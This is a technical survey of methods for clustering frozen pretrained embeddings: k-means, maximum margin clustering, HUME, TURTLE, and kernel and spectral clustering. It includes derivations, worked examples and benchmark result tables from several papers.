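In these experiments, Lowe and colleagues reduced the embeddings with UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to preserve each point's neighbourhood, before applying most of the clustering methods. This gave better results than the original embeddings for every method except spectral clustering, which has a similar step built in. The scores therefore don't measure how k-means performs on raw embeddings. Lowe and colleagues also recommend the silhouette score for judging clusters without labels, as it correlated strongly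 with AMI. It compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A high score indicates compact, well-separated clusters, but not that they follow the labelling the user wants. In the box example, clusters based on the background would score higher.

### Measurements on newer encoders

Xiao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CLUBench*, ran k-means directly on embeddings from a CLIP encoder. The clustering accuracy depended strongly on the kind of class:

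| Image dataset | Classes | k-means accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 10 varied object types | 99.0% |
| STL-10 | 10 animals and vehicles | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 animals and vehicles, in small images | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 broad categories | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 15 dog breeds | 51.4% |

ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-Dogs both consist of ImageNet photos, so the difference between them comes mostly from the classes. K-means averaged 77.4% on these five datasets and spectral clustering 76.2%. Xiao and colleagues warn that the pretraining data may include the benchmarks' classes, which could inflate the scores.

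For text, the choice of encoder mattered more:

| Text dataset | BERT | Llama 3 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 53.8% | 75.5% | 83.4% |
| Enron emails, two classes | 58.8% | 62.7% | 97.1% |
| Reuters news topics | 53.4% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups, discussion topics | 15.0% | 62.7% | 63.5% |
| Web of Science abstracts, by field | 31.0% | 60.4% | 58.8% |

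On the film reviews, k-means on BERT embeddings scores close to the chance level of 50%. The benchmark does not include linear probes, so the table does not show whether the embeddings lack sentiment information or encode it in directions with little variance. A linear probe on the same embeddings would distinguish the two cases, as it did for the Ki67 images.

Changing the embedding can improve k-means even with strong encoders. *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations via Fusion of Global Semantic and Local Relational Embeddings* (2026) combines an image's overall embedding with features that describe its relations to similar images. K-means scores rose on most of 18 datasets for several CLIP models and the largest DINOv2 model, though each result comes from a single run.

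## Clustering by searching for the widest-margin labelling

K-means mixed the classes in the two-strip example because it forms compact groups, and the strips are long. Another approach is to choose the labelling that a linear classifier can separate with the largest margin, out of all possible labellings of the points. The line between the two strips has a margin of 1, however long the strips are. A cut across the middle of the strips passes between neighbouring points, so its margin is only 0.005 when 1,000 points are spaced evenly over a length of 10. The widest-margin labelling is therefore the correct one.

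### Maximum margin clustering

*Maximum Margin Clustering* (Xu, Neufeld and colleagues, 2004) turned this principle into an algorithm for two clusters. It searches for the labels that would give a support vector machine trained on them the largest margin. It also limits the difference in size between the two clusters to exclude two trivial solutions. Giving all points the same label makes the margin unbounded, and separating a single outlier from the rest can also leave a wide gap.

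Trying every labelling is impractical for large $N$, since $N$ points have $2^N$ of them. Xu and colleagues represent a labelling by a matrix $M$ whose entry $m_{ij}$ is 1 if points $i$ and $j$ share a cluster and −1 if they don't. The inverse square of the margin is a convex function of this matrix. Allowing the entries to take any value between −1 and 1 turns the search into a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. The leading eigenvector of the solution gives approximate cluster labels.

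In tests with a Gaussian kernel, the method misclassified 3% of handwritten twos and threes, compared with 6% for spectral clustering and 7% for k-means. On photos of two people's faces, the error rates were 0%, 16.7% and 24.4% respectively. The artificial datasets had only 80 points each. Valizadegan and Jin (2006), in *Generalized Maximum Margin Clustering and Unsupervised Kernel Learning*, point out that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of points. For 10,000 images, $M$ has 100 million entries. The method also requires the boundary to pass through the origin, so users have to centre the data first.

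### HUME: labels that a classifier can predict

*The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (Gadetsky and Brbić, 2023) again searches over labellings, now using frozen embeddings and a different score. Its method, HUME, splits the data in two, trains a linear classifier on the candidate labels of one part, and measures its error on the other. A labelling scores well if the classifier can predict it on the unseen part.

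This test needs more than one encoder, because any hyperplane through an embedding defines a labelling that is linearly separable in that embedding, whether or not it means anything to people. Gadetsky and Brbić observe that classes defined by people tend to be linearly separable in every sufficiently strong encoder. Their method, HUME, therefore generates labels with a linear function of one embedding and tests them with a classifier on another. They compared many candidate labellings of CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.93 between the classifier's test error and the labelling's distance from the true labels.

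HUME's first encoder was a small network pretrained on the target images with MoCo, a contrastive method. The second was a large pretrained model such as DINOv2. On STL-10, HUME reached 90.8% accuracy, k-means on the same two embeddings reached 77.1%, and a supervised linear probe on the MoCo embedding reached 88.9%. The probe had labels but not the DINOv2 embedding, so HUME's higher accuracy does not show that labels are useless. On the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-20, HUME reached 55.5% and the probe reached 72.5%.

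HUME also takes a lot of compute, because it needs an encoder trained on each new dataset and has to differentiate through the classifier's training to improve the labels.

### TURTLE step by step

Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, removed both costs with a method called TURTLE. It uses only frozen pretrained encoders, usually a CLIP model and DINOv2. Let $\phi_1(x)$ and $\phi_2(x)$ be the two embeddings of an image. A "task encoder" assigns the image a probability for each of $C$ clusters:

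$$\tau(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{softmax}(\theta_1 \phi_1(x)) + \mathrm{softmax}(\theta_2 \phi_2(x))\right].$$

The matrices $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the only parameters that define the clusters. They start at random, and each training round goes as follows:

1. Compute the soft labels $\tau(x)$ for a batch of up to 10,000 images.
2. For each encoder, train a linear classifier $w_k$ for ten steps to predict these labels from $\phi_k(x)$. This inner problem is ordinary logistic regression.
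3. Keep the classifiers fixed and change $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to lower the outer objective

$$\sum_x \left[\mathrm{CE}(w_1\phi_1(x), \tau(x)) + \mathrm{CE}(w_2\phi_2(x), \tau(x))\right] - \beta\,(H_1 + H_2).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss between a classifier's prediction and the label. $H_k$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes that encoder $k$ produces, and $\beta$ is its weight. After 6,000 rounds, each image is assigned to its most probable cluster.

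Changing $\theta$ affects the classification loss $\mathcal{L}$ in two ways. It changes the labels directly, and different labels would also have produced different classifiers:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial w}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}.$$

The factor $\partial w/\partial\theta$ takes a lot of computation. TURTLE avoids it by dropping the whole second term, because step 2 has just minimised the same loss on the same images and $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w$ is therefore close to zero. HUME cannot use this shortcut because it measures the loss on images the classifier did not train on.

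For one image, the remaining term, the cross-entropy, is a weighted sum of the losses $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for cluster $c$. Suppose the classifier on CLIP gives a photo a probability of 0.6 for cluster A and 0.4 for B, and the classifier on DINOv2 gives 0.1 and 0.9. The total loss is 2.8 for label A and 1.0 for label B, so the update moves the photo towards B. Over many rounds, the labels settle into a pattern that linear classifiers on both encoders can reproduce.

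TURTLE also needs a way to choose its learning rates without labels. Gadetsky and colleagues ran it with 50 settings per dataset and kept the clustering that a new linear classifier predicted best in cross-validation. On 20 of 26 datasets, the clustering they kept was within 1.5 points of the best of the 50.

### Why gradient descent finds a wide margin

The outer objective has no margin term, but it is connected to the margin through the way gradient descent behaves on separable data. For a linear classifier $w$ with labels $y = \pm 1$, the exponential loss is $\sum e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$. If $w$ separates the classes, doubling it lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ minimizes the loss and $w$ keeps growing during training.

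The gradient is a sum over the points in which each has the weight $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$. A point with a score of 5 has 148 times the weight of a point with a score of 10. When $w$ has doubled, the scores are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the points nearest the boundary influence the direction of $w$, and these are the support vectors. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that after $m$ steps

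$$w_m = \hat w \log m + \tilde w + r_m,$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, $\tilde w$ is a constant vector and $r_m$ vanishes as $m$ grows.

Gadetsky and colleagues substitute this into the outer loss. Only support vectors have a score of exactly 1 under $\hat w$, and their part of the loss adds up to a lower bound on the whole:

$$\mathcal{L}_M \ge \frac{\|\hat w\|^2}{M \eta\, e^{\|r_M\|}},$$

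where $M$ is the number of inner steps and $\eta$ the step size. The margin is $1/\|\hat w\|$, so halving the margin quadruples the bound, and a labelling with a narrow margin cannot reach a low loss.

The proposition covers a simpler method than TURTLE. It assumes two classes, one encoder, the exponential loss, many inner steps, labels that are linearly separable in the embedding, and support vectors that span the data. TURTLE takes ten inner steps, and $\log 10$ is only 2.3, so $\tilde w$ can still matter, although some runs start each round from the previous round's classifiers. Gadetsky and colleagues call the result rather informal. The proposition also bounds the loss only from below, so it doesn't prove that the labelling with the lowest loss has the widest margin.

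### The one-class solution and unequal classes

A classifier can predict the labels perfectly if every image is in the same cluster. TURTLE and HUME prevent this by including an entropy term in their objectives. For average cluster shares $p_1, \dots, p_C$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one cluster contains every image and largest when all clusters have equal shares.

The term therefore builds in the assumption that the true classes are about equally common. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90:10 split. At the default weight of 10, the uneven split makes the objective 3.7 higher than the even split does. A classifier that guesses has a cross-entropy of 0.69 per image, so if the classification loss is an average over images, balance affects the objective far more than separability does. If a dataset has 90 healthy patients and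 10 diseased ones, and the term produces two clusters of 50, clustering accuracy is at most 60%, even if the classes are far apart.

Gadetsky and colleagues tested several weights for the term. On the 21 datasets they count as balanced, the choice made little difference as long as the term was present. On the five imbalanced ones, a well-chosen weight improved accuracy, but finding it requires labels or knowledge of the class sizes. They also trained TURTLE on the test images instead of the training images. Accuracy was almost the same on all datasets except Caltech101 and Flowers102, whose training sets are balanced and whose test sets are not.

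Other clustering methods that assume equal class sizes have the same weakness. *Beyond Looking Up, Try Looking Around* (2026) clusters short texts with optimal transport, which assigns points to clusters at the lowest total cost while fixing how many points each cluster receives. Replacing the standard version with one designed for unequal classes raised accuracy from 47.1% to 82.4% on a set of tweets and from 58.4% to 73.5% on news headlines. On three datasets with more balanced classes, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. *PROTOCOL* (2025) lists several related methods, including one that assigns labels in proportion to class size. Someone who knows the rough class proportions could replace TURTLE's entropy term with a penalty for departing from them.

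### Results on 26 datasets

Gadetsky and colleagues evaluated TURTLE on 26 image datasets, including everyday objects, satellite photos and tissue slides. The table shows the accuracy of three methods on the same CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 embeddings, averaged over three runs. In this comparison, HUME ran without its own specially trained encoder, and the table gives the better of its two versions.

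| Dataset | k-means | HUME | TURTLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 68.9% | 75.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 object types | 75.1% | 83.9% | 89.1% |
| Food101, dishes | 78.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| Birdsnap, bird species | 54.0% | 57.3% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet | 64.8% | 68.1% | 72.4% |

The headline ImageNet result of 72.9% is slightly above the three-run average. TURTLE took less than five minutes on the 1.3 million ImageNet images, while HUME took more than three hours.

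CLIP's zero-shot classifier is a useful comparison because it differs from TURTLE only in taking its linear weights from class names rather than from the arrangement of the unlabelled images. With the same single ViT-L/14 embedding, TURTLE did better on 13 of the 26 datasets, and the averages were close. Adding DINOv2 put TURTLE ahead on 15 datasets and by about 4 points on average. Its largest gains were 35 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and 21 on MNIST. Zero-shot CLIP did better on ImageNet, scoring 75.5%. The comparison favours TURTLE slightly, because clustering accuracy uses the true labels to match clusters to classes.

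TURTLE came within 3 points of supervised probes on the same CLIP embedding for five datasets: STL-10, CIFAR-10, Flowers102, Food101 and Hateful Memes. Labels added almost nothing on the first four. The small gap on Hateful Memes is less informative because the probes themselves barely work there. Probes on several other CLIP encoders reached only 55 to 60% on this two-class task, and clustering accuracy with two clusters is never below 50%.

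Across the 26 datasets, the correlation between TURTLE's accuracy and the probe's was 0.87. Datasets that are easy for a probe therefore tend to be easy for TURTLE, but the gap between their accuracies can still be large on any one dataset.

TURTLE uses no labels for the target dataset, but its encoders still reflect human choices. For example, CLIP learned from captions, and DINOv2's developers sought out images similar to those in Food101 and Stanford Cars. *Position* (2026) argues that papers on "unsupervised" learning should state which parts of their pipeline depend on human supervision or selected data.

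### The failure on Stanford Cars

Stanford Cars contains photos of 196 car models. In one experiment, Gadetsky and colleagues gave TURTLE a smaller CLIP encoder, ResNet-50, together with DINOv2. They compared it with prompt tuning, which starts from CLIP's class names and adapts them to unlabelled images. For each dataset, the table shows the best of three prompt-tuning methods, all of which used only CLIP ResNet-50. The last column shows the accuracy of a supervised probe on DINOv2 alone.

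| Dataset | TURTLE | Prompt tuning with class names | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 99.7% | 72.7% | 99.7% |
| EuroSAT | 95.5% | 54.8% | 97.3% |
| Oxford Pets | 90.9% | 89.9% | 96.6% |
| DTD, textures | 57.0% | 46.8% | 85.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 32.6% | 62.1% | 91.3% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 25.3% | 18.7% | 87.8% |

On flowers, the clusters are as accurate as a probe trained with labels. The probe also shows that flat boundaries nearly separate car and aircraft models in DINOv2's embedding, but TURTLE found mostly other groupings on those datasets. On cars, TURTLE did worse with DINOv2 than with CLIP ResNet-50 alone, where it scored 37.0%. Class names helped more than the stronger embedding, presumably because they specify that images should be grouped by model.

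The likely cause is that many labellings of the car photos are linearly separable, and grouping by body type, colour or camera angle may give a wider margin than grouping by car model. K-means had the same problem in the example with background, pose and breed. The margins there are 3, 2 and 1, so a search for the widest margin would also choose the background. A second encoder helps only if it makes the unwanted groupings harder to separate, and both encoders probably represent colour and angle well.

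Alternatively, the true labels may have a lower loss than the clusters, but the search didn't find them. Both problems are hard to detect without labels. On a labelled benchmark, one can compare the loss for the true classes with the loss for the clusters. If the true classes have a lower loss, a better search could find them. If they have a higher loss, the objective is wrong for that dataset.

### Later methods

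Some newer methods add text to make the wanted grouping more prominent. In *Hierarchical Textual Knowledge for Enhanced Image Clustering*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2026) first match groups of images to nouns from a dictionary. A language model then merges the nouns into concepts and lists visible features that distinguish similar concepts, such as leg length for two dog breeds. They use the resulting text features as TURTLE's second embedding. The table shows average accuracy over 20 datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller model than ViT-L/14.

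| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| k-means | 53.6% |
| TURTLE, CLIP embedding only | 55.5% |
| TURTLE with nouns only | 55.8% |
| Zero-shot CLIP with the true class names | 56.7% |
| TURTLE with concepts and features | 59.3% |

With this one embedding, TURTLE beats k-means by only 1.9 points on average, with large gains on some datasets and losses on others. On Flowers102, TURTLE raised accuracy from 71.5% to 87.2%, but on CLEVR, where the task is to count objects, it lowered accuracy from 27.6% to 24.6%.

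Another approach changes the embedding before the search. *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations via Fusion of Global Semantic and Local Relational Embeddings* trains a small network on top of CLIP ViT-L/14 without labels, then clusters its output with a linear classifier that learns from its own labels, much as TURTLE does. It reached 90.0% accuracy on ImageNet-Dogs and 67.9% on ImageNet, compared with TURTLE's 74.4% and 56.6%. K-means on the adapted embeddings reached 89.4% on ImageNet-Dogs, so most of the gain there came from the embedding. On ImageNet it reached 60.3%, so the search contributed more there. The method uses an additional network pretrained on ImageNet to extract features for relations between image parts, but a version using only CLIP reached 87.9% on ImageNet-Dogs.

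### An unknown number of classes

HUME, TURTLE and both of these successors require the user to supply the number of classes, and the margin can't be used to choose it. For points on a line, the best division into $C$ clusters cuts at the $C-1$ widest gaps, and its margin is half the narrowest of these gaps. Adding a cluster therefore never widens the margin, so the criterion always favours the fewest clusters.

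The number of clusters requested also determines which grouping the search returns. Gadetsky and colleagues ran TURTLE on subsets of ImageNet that have both coarse and fine labels. On one subset, it scored 73.1% with 13 broad categories and 85.5% with 260 narrower ones. On a subset of living things, it scored higher with the broader categories, at 96.0% for 17 categories and 87.0% for 68.

*CAESAR* (2026) clusters frozen embeddings and estimates the number of clusters, using the same settings for all datasets and encoders. It reports estimates close to the true number and higher scores than the other methods it tested on the same embeddings, including one that was given the true number. *Dimensionally Reduced Open-World Clustering* (2025) reduces the embeddings with a nonlinear method, runs k-means for different numbers of clusters and keeps the number with the best silhouette score. Its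 results were competitive with those obtained using the true number.

Very unequal class sizes make the number of clusters harder to estimate. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) clustered DINOv3 embeddings of 30 species with HDBSCAN, a density-based method that determines the number of clusters itself. The estimate was as good with 20 to 200 images per species as with equal numbers. With the much larger differences in image counts typical of wildlife cameras, HDBSCAN returned an average of 415 clusters for birds and 304 for mammals. The paper recommends these HDBSCAN settings only when no species has more than about 400 images.

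## Kernel and spectral clustering on frozen embeddings

K-means and TURTLE both divide the embedding space with flat boundaries. If one class curves around another, no flat boundary can separate them. Kernel k-means and spectral clustering can produce curved boundaries. Both start from pairwise similarities and optimise nearly the same quantity. But on embeddings from strong encoders, they beat plain k-means less often than this flexibility might suggest.

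### From k-means to kernel k-means

K-means uses the data only through distances between points and centroids. Suppose a feature map $\Phi$ first sends every point into another space, and let $c_j$ be the mean of the $n_j$ points of cluster $S_j$ in that space. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|\Phi(x) - c_j\|^2 = k(x, x) - \frac{2}{n_j}\sum_{y \in S_j} k(x, y) + \frac{1}{n_j^2}\sum_{y, z \in S_j} k(y, z).$$

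Every term is a sum of kernel values, so the algorithm never has to compute $\Phi$ or a centroid. It starts from an initial assignment of points to clusters, evaluates this formula for every point and cluster, moves each point to the nearest cluster, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The drawback is that it needs a matrix with one entry for every pair of points.

The first term is the same for all clusters, so it doesn't affect the choice. The second favours the cluster whose members are most similar to $x$ on average. The third corrects for how similar the cluster's members are to each other. Adding up the distances over all points gives the total cost:

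$$\sum_x k(x, x) - \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x, y \in S_j} k(x, y).$$

Kernel k-means looks for groups whose members are highly similar to each other. With the linear kernel $k(x, y) = x \cdot y$, it is ordinary k-means. Like ordinary k-means, kernel k-means can stop at a suboptimal solution.

### The two-ring example

Suppose equal numbers of points lie evenly on two rings around the origin, with radii 1 and 3. K-means minimises the mean squared distance from each point to its cluster's centroid. Splitting the points by ring puts both centroids at the origin, so the mean squared distance is $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$, the same as with a single cluster. A straight cut through the centre puts the centroid of each half $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ from the origin, which lowers the mean squared distance to $5 - 1.27^2 = 3.38$. The k-means objective in the plane is therefore lower for a split that mixes the rings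 evenly than for one that separates them.

Suppose the squared radius is added as a third coordinate, which is 1 on the inner ring and 9 on the outer one. The within-cluster variance of the ring split is still 5, because the new coordinate is constant within each ring. The within-cluster variance of the straight cut rises by 16, because each half contains both values. Splitting the data into two clusters can't reduce the variance by more than the variance along the data's most variable direction, which here is the new coordinate, with a variance of 16. The ring split achieves this maximum reduction, from 21 to 5, so no other split has a lower within-cluster variance.

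The corresponding kernel is $k(x, y) = x \cdot y + \|x\|^2\|y\|^2$. Choosing it required knowing that the rings differ in radius. A Gaussian kernel doesn't need that knowledge, but its width $\sigma$ matters:

| Space | Cost of the ring split | Cost of the straight cut |
|---|---|---|
| The plane | 5.00 | 3.38 |
| The plane plus the squared radius | 5.00 | 19.38 |
| Gaussian kernel, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.75 |
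| Gaussian kernel, $\sigma = 5$ | 0.16 | 0.12 |

With a kernel width of 1, a point is similar mainly to its neighbours on the same ring. With a width of 5, almost as large as the outer ring's diameter, the straight cut scores better than separating the rings, as it does with k-means.

### Spectral clustering step by step

Spectral clustering treats the points as a graph and looks for groups with few links between them. For $n$ points and $K$ clusters, it goes as follows:

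1. Compute an affinity $A_{ij}$ for every pair of points, for example with a Gaussian kernel. Often, set all affinities to zero except those between near neighbours.
2. Add up the affinities of each point to get its degree $d_i$, and put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$.
3. Form the normalised Laplacian $L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$.
4. Find the $K$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues and write them as the columns of a matrix $Y$, which then has one row of $K$ numbers per point.
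5. Run k-means on these rows, usually after rescaling each row to length one.

The Laplacian measures how much a vector $y$ varies along the links of the graph:

$$y^\top L y = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\left(\frac{y_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{y_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2.$$

If the graph consists of $K$ pieces with no links between them, $K$ independent vectors make this sum exactly zero. In the matrix with these vectors as columns, the rows for points in the same piece all point in the same direction. Scaling each row to unit length makes those rows identical, so k-means has only $K$ distinct points to group.

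With 100 points on each of the two rings and every point linked to its ten nearest neighbours, no link joins the rings, because they are 2 apart and the tenth neighbour on the outer ring is less than 1 away. Spectral clustering therefore separates the rings exactly, as it does the long parallel strips that k-means failed to separate. A few stray links between the rings do little harm. The straight cut severs 15 links at each of the four places where it crosses a ring, or 60 in all, while the ring split severs only the stray links. The ring split is therefore the better cut as long as there are fewer than 60 stray links.

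The normalised adjacency matrix $D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$ also appears in the theory of contrastive pretraining. In that theory, the graph links views of the same image, and a network learns the matrix's eigenvectors as its embedding. Spectral clustering on frozen embeddings computes eigenvectors again, using a new graph that links images with similar embeddings.

### The link to weighted kernel k-means

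Dhillon, Guan and Kulis showed in *Kernel k-means: spectral clustering and normalized cuts* (2004) that the two methods have the same objective if kernel k-means gives each point a suitable weight. With weights $w_i$ and weighted centroids, the cost of kernel k-means becomes

$$\sum_i w_i k_{ii} - \sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_{i \in S_j} w_i}\sum_{i, l \in S_j} w_i w_l k_{il}.$$

Set $w_i = d_i$ and $k_{il} = A_{il}/(d_i d_l)$. The weights cancel the denominators, and the second term becomes

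$$\sum_j \frac{\text{links}(S_j, S_j)}{\deg(S_j)},$$

where $\text{links}(S_j, S_j)$ is the total affinity inside cluster $j$ and $\deg(S_j)$ is the sum of its degrees. The first term doesn't depend on the clustering. Minimising the cost therefore means maximising the share of each cluster's affinity that stays inside it. The normalised cut, which adds up the shares that lead outside, equals $K$ minus this sum, so minimising one minimises the other.

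The matrix $A_{il}/(d_i d_l)$ may not be a valid kernel, because some of its eigenvalues can be negative. Adding $s/d_i$ to each diagonal entry, with $s$ large enough, makes it valid. This adds $s(n - K)$ to the objective for every clustering, so the best clustering stays the same.

The normalised cut equals $\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top L Y)$ if $Y_{ij}$ is $\sqrt{d_i/\deg(S_j)}$ for points in cluster $j$ and zero otherwise. The columns of this $Y$ are orthonormal. Spectral clustering keeps them orthonormal but drops the requirement that the entries come from an actual clustering. The bottom eigenvectors of $L$ solve this relaxed problem exactly, and a final k-means step turns them back into clusters. Weighted kernel k-means works on the original problem directly but can get stuck in a local optimum. If the two methods give different results with the same affinities, the cause is the weighting or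 the search, since both can represent the same curved boundaries.

### The Gaussian kernel on unit-length embeddings

CLIP embeddings have length one, and for such vectors $\|x - y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot y$. The Gaussian kernel then depends only on the cosine similarity $s = x \cdot y$:

$$e^{-\|x - y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)} = e^{-(1 - s)/\sigma^2}.$$

The kernel is an increasing function of the cosine similarity $s$, so every point has the same nearest neighbours under both. The kernel only changes how quickly similarity falls off. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give kernel values of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.007. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, they give 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95.

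A wide Gaussian kernel is almost linear, because

$$e^{-(1 - s)/\sigma^2} = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\left(1 + \frac{s}{\sigma^2} + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^4} + \dots\right).$$

For $\sigma^2 = 10$ and cosines between 0 and 1, the quadratic term is at most 5% of the linear one. Adding a constant to every kernel value doesn't change the k-means objective of any clustering, and multiplying all values by a positive factor doesn't change which clustering minimizes it. Kernel k-means with a wide Gaussian therefore gives nearly the same result as ordinary k-means. Spectral clustering with a wide Gaussian is also close to a linear method, because all degrees are nearly equal, the first eigenvector is nearly constant, and the next ones approximate the leading principal components of the embeddings.

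### Bandwidth and nearest neighbours

If the kernel is too narrow, each point is similar only to itself and the affinities contain almost no information about groups. A common compromise ties the width to the typical distance between points. Xiao and colleagues write the kernel as $e^{-\gamma\|x - y\|^2}$ and set the base value of $\gamma$ to one divided by twice the median squared distance. They then try multiples of it from 0.01 to 100 for kernel k-means and from 0.1 to 10 for spectral clustering.

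Even with a sensible kernel width, most of an image's affinity can be to images in other classes. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 1,000 images, with a cosine of 0.8 between images of the same class and 0.6 between images of different classes. Most pairs come from different classes, so the median squared distance is 0.8 and the base $\gamma$ is 0.625. The affinity is then 0.78 within a class and 0.61 between classes. Because there are nine times as many images outside each class as inside it, 88% of an image's total affinity is to other classes. At ten times the base $\gamma$, the share is still 42%. Spectral clustering could find the classes in this idealised case because the pattern is perfectly regular, but similarities between real images vary, and that variation can easily hide such a weak contrast.

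Keeping only near neighbours removes this background. *Delving into Spectral Clustering with Vision-Language Representations* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets $A_{ij}$ to zero unless images $i$ and $j$ are each among the other's $q$ nearest neighbours. If an image's 30 nearest neighbours all belong to its class, it has no affinity to images outside the class, whatever the kernel width. But if $q$ is too small, the graph breaks into more pieces than there are classes, and the eigenvectors no longer determine which pieces belong together. If $q$ exceeds the number of images in a class, some links have to cross a class boundary.

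Truncation may also explain why the choice of kernel matters so little. Peng and colleagues ran spectral clustering on CLIP embeddings with six standard kernels, including linear and polynomial. Average accuracy over eight datasets ranged from 62.4% with the sigmoid kernel to 64.6% with the Gaussian. K-means reached 63.7%.

### CLUBench: the encoder decides how much a kernel adds

In CLUBench, spectral clustering averaged about a point below k-means on CLIP embeddings of five image datasets. It led by half a point or less on STL-10, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-Dogs and trailed by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. Most of the deficit came from CIFAR-20, where it scored 46.4% against 52.2% for k-means.

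The text results differ more between encoders. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when spectral clustering replaces k-means on the same embeddings.

| Text dataset | BERT | Llama 3 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | +43.4 | +4.3 | +1.1 |
| Web of Science | +18.5 | +2.0 | +5.6 |
| Enron | +8.9 | +17.5 | −1.4 |
| IMDB | +4.6 | +10.6 | +4.8 |
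| Reuters | −3.7 | −16.6 | −3.4 |
| Average | +14.3 | +3.5 | +1.4 |

Switching from k-means to spectral clustering raises the average score from 42.4% to 56.7% with BERT, but only from 79.0% to 80.4% with the OpenAI model. BERT's gain on 20 Newsgroups, from 15.0% to 58.4%, suggests that it places posts on the same topic near each other but doesn't arrange each topic in a compact group. A stronger encoder removes most of this problem. K-means on the OpenAI embeddings scores more than 20 points higher on average than spectral clustering on BERT's, so changing the encoder helped more than changing the clustering method.

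Spectral clustering did worse than k-means on Reuters with all three encoders, by as much as 16.6 points with Llama 3. Switching to spectral clustering is therefore risky without labels to check the result, even if it does better on average.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the methods on 131 datasets, most of them tables of measurements rather than embeddings. They report accuracy with default settings and with the best settings for each dataset.

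| Method | Default settings | Best settings for each dataset | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 59.3% | 63.6% | 6 |
| Kernel k-means | 57.6% | 64.1% | 10 |
| Spectral clustering | 58.8% | 68.8% | 11 |

Kernel k-means barely differs from k-means in either column. Spectral clustering is clearly ahead only in the second, but finding the best settings requires the true labels, which are unavailable in a real clustering problem. Choosing settings this way also gives a larger advantage to methods with more settings to choose from.

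Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model could choose a clustering algorithm and its settings from measurable properties of the dataset, without labels. The best model averaged 59.7% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for always using k-means. Using labels to choose among all 24 algorithms would have given 74.7%, so most of the benefit of tuning was out of reach without them.

The possible overlap between pretraining data and test sets matters less for comparisons between clustering methods than for absolute scores, because all the methods receive the same embeddings.

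### VLM4Cluster: five kinds of method under one setup

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4Cluster*, compared 17 clustering methods on embeddings from one encoder, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million image–text pairs. They averaged ten runs per method. Besides k-means and spectral clustering, the benchmark covers three other kinds of method:

- Subspace methods, such as EnSC, describe each image as a combination of a few other images and cluster the resulting graph.
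- Deep methods train a small network on top of the frozen embeddings. TEMI, for example, trains it to give neighbouring images the same cluster.
- Language-assisted methods add information from a dictionary of nouns. NTK-SC, from the paper by Peng and colleagues, is one of them.

The table shows clustering accuracy in per cent. PRO-DSC is a deep method that builds on the subspace idea.

| Dataset | k-means | Spectral | EnSC | PRO-DSC | TEMI | NTK-SC |
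|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 82.2 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-20 | 48.6 | 52.8 | 52.1 | 58.1 | 58.7 | 52.7 |
| ImageNet-10 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 60.3 | 43.9 | 42.4 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| DTD, textures | 50.9 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| UCF-101, human actions | 58.7 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 72.2 |
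| CIFAR-100 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 40.6 | 38.4 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Places-365, scenes | 30.8 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 25.4 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| Aircraft | 21.6 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 26.3 |
| Cars | 53.4 | 45.4 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| Flowers | 72.4 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 68.7 | 49.6 | 80.9 |
| Food | 57.6 | 55.3 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 75.2 | 69.9 |
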